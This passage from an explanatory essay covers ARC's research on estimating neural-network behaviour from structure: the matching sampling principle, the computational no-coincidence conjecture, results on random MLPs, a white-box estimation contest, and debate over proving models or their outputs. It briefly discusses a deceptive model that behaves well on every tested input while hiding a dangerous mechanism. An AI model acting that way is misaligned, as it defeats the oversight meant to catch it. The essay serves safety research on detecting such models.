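(ARC writes $1/\varepsilon^2$ for $N$.) This version has a loophole, because $\pi$ can simply state the average output, which $G$ then repeats. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The estimator has to predict the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$:

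$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,N)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

With a 100-bit context, there are about 10³⁰ averages to predict, far too many for $\pi$ to list. The condition applies to the average over contexts rather than to every context, because some contexts could describe a hard computation that an explanation written in advance can't account for.

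An explanation is of no use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version with two programs that receive the same random seed $s$. The training program $T$ produces the weights $T(s)$, while the explaining program $E$ produces the explanation $E(s)$ in about the same time. The error condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s),E(s),c,N)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big].$$

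If $E$ takes as long as $T$, a developer uses twice as much compute as training alone would take, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

The explaining program has access to the training process because the finished weights may not be enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its outputs, and the ARC overview notes that this would apply to neural networks too. A short proof about a scrambled network could still exist, since someone who kept the original program and a record of the scrambling could repeat the process and show that the result matches the network. But nobody else could be expected to find that proof from the weights.

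ARC doesn't require $G$ to check that the explanation is true. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. The explaining program can detect this selection but can't give a short proof of it, so $G$ has to accept the explanation without checking it. False advice can therefore make $G$'s estimate wrong, while it can only weaken the permutation verifier's bound. ARC relies on the whole procedure being accurate on average over random seeds.

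The principle has a serious gap because "mechanistic" is undefined. Ordinary sampling takes the time of $N$ runs and has exactly the permitted expected error, so the principle would be trivially true without the third condition. ARC says its researchers agree well enough on the word's meaning to use the principle as a guide. That may be enough for choosing research problems, but nobody can prove or refute the general statement until someone defines the word.

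### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) contains a conjecture with no undefined terms. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC turns this idea into a statement about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that can also run backward. Such a circuit $R$ maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and no two inputs give the same output.

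Let $P(R)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a fast (polynomial-time) program $V$ that reads a circuit and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

- for every circuit with property $P$, some advice of reasonable (polynomial) length makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

To see why $P$ would be an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all possible inputs. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does. The chance that none of them does is about

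$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, a random circuit should violate the property on about a thousand of the million or so relevant inputs, and the chance of no violation is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and a short $\pi$ could describe this. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such structure.

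ARC rejected two earlier versions of the conjecture. One was about circuits that return 1 on every input, but a program could recognize nearly all of those without an explanation, by testing a few random inputs. The other was about circuits that never return a string of zeros. In both cases, many natural random circuits give the same output on almost every input, so the supposed coincidence would be common.

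The conjecture is a weak form of NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The two would be equivalent if the 99% were 100%. The remaining 1% allows verifiers to accept strong evidence instead of proof. Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions.

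Property $P$ is an instance of the safety template, with $D$ uniform over inputs that end in $n$ zeros, a checker that rejects outputs that end in $n$ zeros, and $\varepsilon = 0$. But $V$ may also accept circuits that lack the property. For example, if a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, $P$ holds with probability about $1/e$, or 37%, by the same kind of estimate. $V$ has to accept every such circuit for which $P$ holds, and ARC expects it to accept the others too, since they have the same visible structure. A safety case that relied on $V$ alone would then be wrong about most of these circuits.

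The conjecture also leaves open whether anyone can find the advice, and whether a trained network's good behavior is the kind of coincidence it covers. ARC treats the conjecture as a test of its more general belief that networks have explanations. If the conjecture turned out to be false for a reason that concerned explanations, and not just its wording, ARC might change its research direction.

### Evidence from random networks

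The successful tests of the matching sampling principle so far use random weights. The first problem ARC solved, which concerns half-spaces, was to estimate the probability that a random vector is within 90 degrees of all of $k$ random directions. This equals the probability that a network with one random ReLU layer returns only zeros. ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region that remains. ARC extended the method to random logical formulas and certain random matrices, but not to directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

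*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) covers deeper networks, with normally distributed weights and inputs. The algorithm computes an approximate description of how the activations are distributed, layer by layer, without ever running the network.

For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after a ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$. Estimating this from 10,000 samples has a typical error of 0.006. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly normal. The algorithm tracks means, covariances and their higher-order counterparts, called cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution.

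For a fixed number of layers and a high enough accuracy target, the paper proves that this method can match the accuracy of $N$ samples in roughly the time it takes to run the network $N/n$ times, where $n is the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These factors count arithmetic operations, and the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimized the code.

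The theorem bounds the error on average over random weights. It doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular network, as a compact proof would.

The results for rare events are more relevant to catastrophes. The researchers replaced the last ReLU in a network with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3. With 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With similar computation, the algorithm's relative error was under 30% at a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it remained more accurate than the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below that 1 in 5,695 threshold. This supports the hope that structure helps most where samples are scarcest. But the rare event here is an extreme value in a random network, while training might have selected a dangerous model's rare behavior.

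ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the induction step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, but that step is missing. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track.

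The closest result is for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. ARC approximates such a network by a polynomial and includes the coefficients in the explanation. The average output then depends on an infinite sum of products of these coefficients. Brute force can approximate this sum in the time allowed if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution.

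Later work has not closed this gap. According to the ARC overview, its researchers still have not found a non-trivial problem involving learned structure that they fully understand, and continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

ARC has also opened the random case to outsiders. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), it offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, because its own algorithms break down as depth grows. The contest permits sampling, which tests ARC's expectation that the best methods will avoid it. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) lists networks of 256 neurons by 32 layers for the first phase and 1,024 by 16 for the second, which closed on October 17. In November, ARC's blog still had no post with results. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by a participant, says that most of the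 strong entries are undocumented. One contestant found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, and nearly all of them lacked a description of the method.

### What AI provers change

Gross told Filan in 2025 that the best AI models were basically able to write the long but routine proofs that software verification requires. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, had already reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Gross expected an AI to reach gold that year. By 2026, AI systems were also developing and formalizing new theorems, as in the work on attention heads.

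AI provers could also search for compact proofs about trained networks. Until now, the lack of a short proof about a network could just mean that nobody had spent enough months looking for one. If strong AI provers also fail to find one, that will be better evidence that none exists. The 432-parameter recurrent network would be a good test, because its weights fit on a page and its task has an exact definition.

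A theorem about a large language model would be very long to state, because the statement has to include the model's weights. At one weight per line, a model with a trillion parameters would need a trillion lines before the proof began. If the checker were a trained detector, the statement would have to include the detector's weights too. A prover also can't decide what $C$ should be, and it could prove a badly chosen statement as rigorously as a good one.

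Checking proofs may become a bottleneck too. Gross told Filan that verified software has typically needed 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, the Linux operating system, with 30 million lines of code, would need 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. He thought AI could write them, but the time existing proof assistants take often grows much faster than the code. In his doctoral work, one approach would have taken over 4 million years to check. He attributed nearly all of this to the design of the proof assistants, so better engineering could presumably fix much of it.

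AI provers may not be able to settle the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property $P$ by chance. An AI might still find a verifier $V$ that appears to work.

### The case for estimates

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano argues that estimates based on structure nearly always succeed in the end. When a calculation in mathematics or physics gives a surprising result, researchers eventually find an explanation whose predictions roughly match it. Machine learning is the exception; for example, the only known way to predict GPT-5.6's success rate on random math problems is to run it.

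Christiano considers it very likely that explanations exist for everything a network does, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Overall, he thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he expects a good chance of knowing within six to twelve months.

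These numbers are one person's judgment about his own organization. The results on random networks provide some support for the first bet but little evidence about the second, since a random network has no learned structure to find. Proofs are attractive against a deceptive model because they can't be wrong about the stated claim, and estimates lack that guarantee. ARC answers that an estimate built from the model's structure would reflect a dangerous mechanism even if the model behaved well on every tested input. That requires an explanation that omits nothing important.

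### Proving the model or proving its outputs

Gross told Filan in 2025 that he had not yet encountered anything that seemed like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, at least for models that developers are willing to change. This is weak evidence that such proofs are feasible, since the published accuracy proofs cover only very small networks.

Guaranteed safe AI is a research program that seeks proofs that AI systems behave safely. Filan found its best-known paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by David Dalrymple and others, ambiguous about whether the proofs should concern the AI or its outputs. For practical guarantees, Gross would rather prove things about the outputs.

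The argument for verifying an AI's outputs is strongest for software. Suppose an AI writes a program to control a machine, together with a proof that the program never lets the machine exceed a certain speed. A proof checker can verify this without any information about the AI's weights or intentions. The program is also much smaller than the AI that wrote it, and the property has an exact definition.

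Filan doubted that this would cover the most important systems. Aircraft still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, apparently because people do these jobs better than any verifiable program could. A large, messy network might also perform best in such settings. Gross conceded that he might be underestimating how powerful future proof-writing systems will be, and that high-stakes uses might need proofs about messy systems.

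The approach also has limits that better provers won't remove. A speed limit is easy to formalize, but there is no comparable definition of safe advice to a patient or a government. Even for software, the proof covers only the properties someone thought to state.

If a messy network turns out to be the best controller, Gross would simplify it and work out the principles it uses, then have an AI write a new program from scratch that follows the same principles and is easier to verify. The theorem would be about the new program, so the trained weights would not appear in it.
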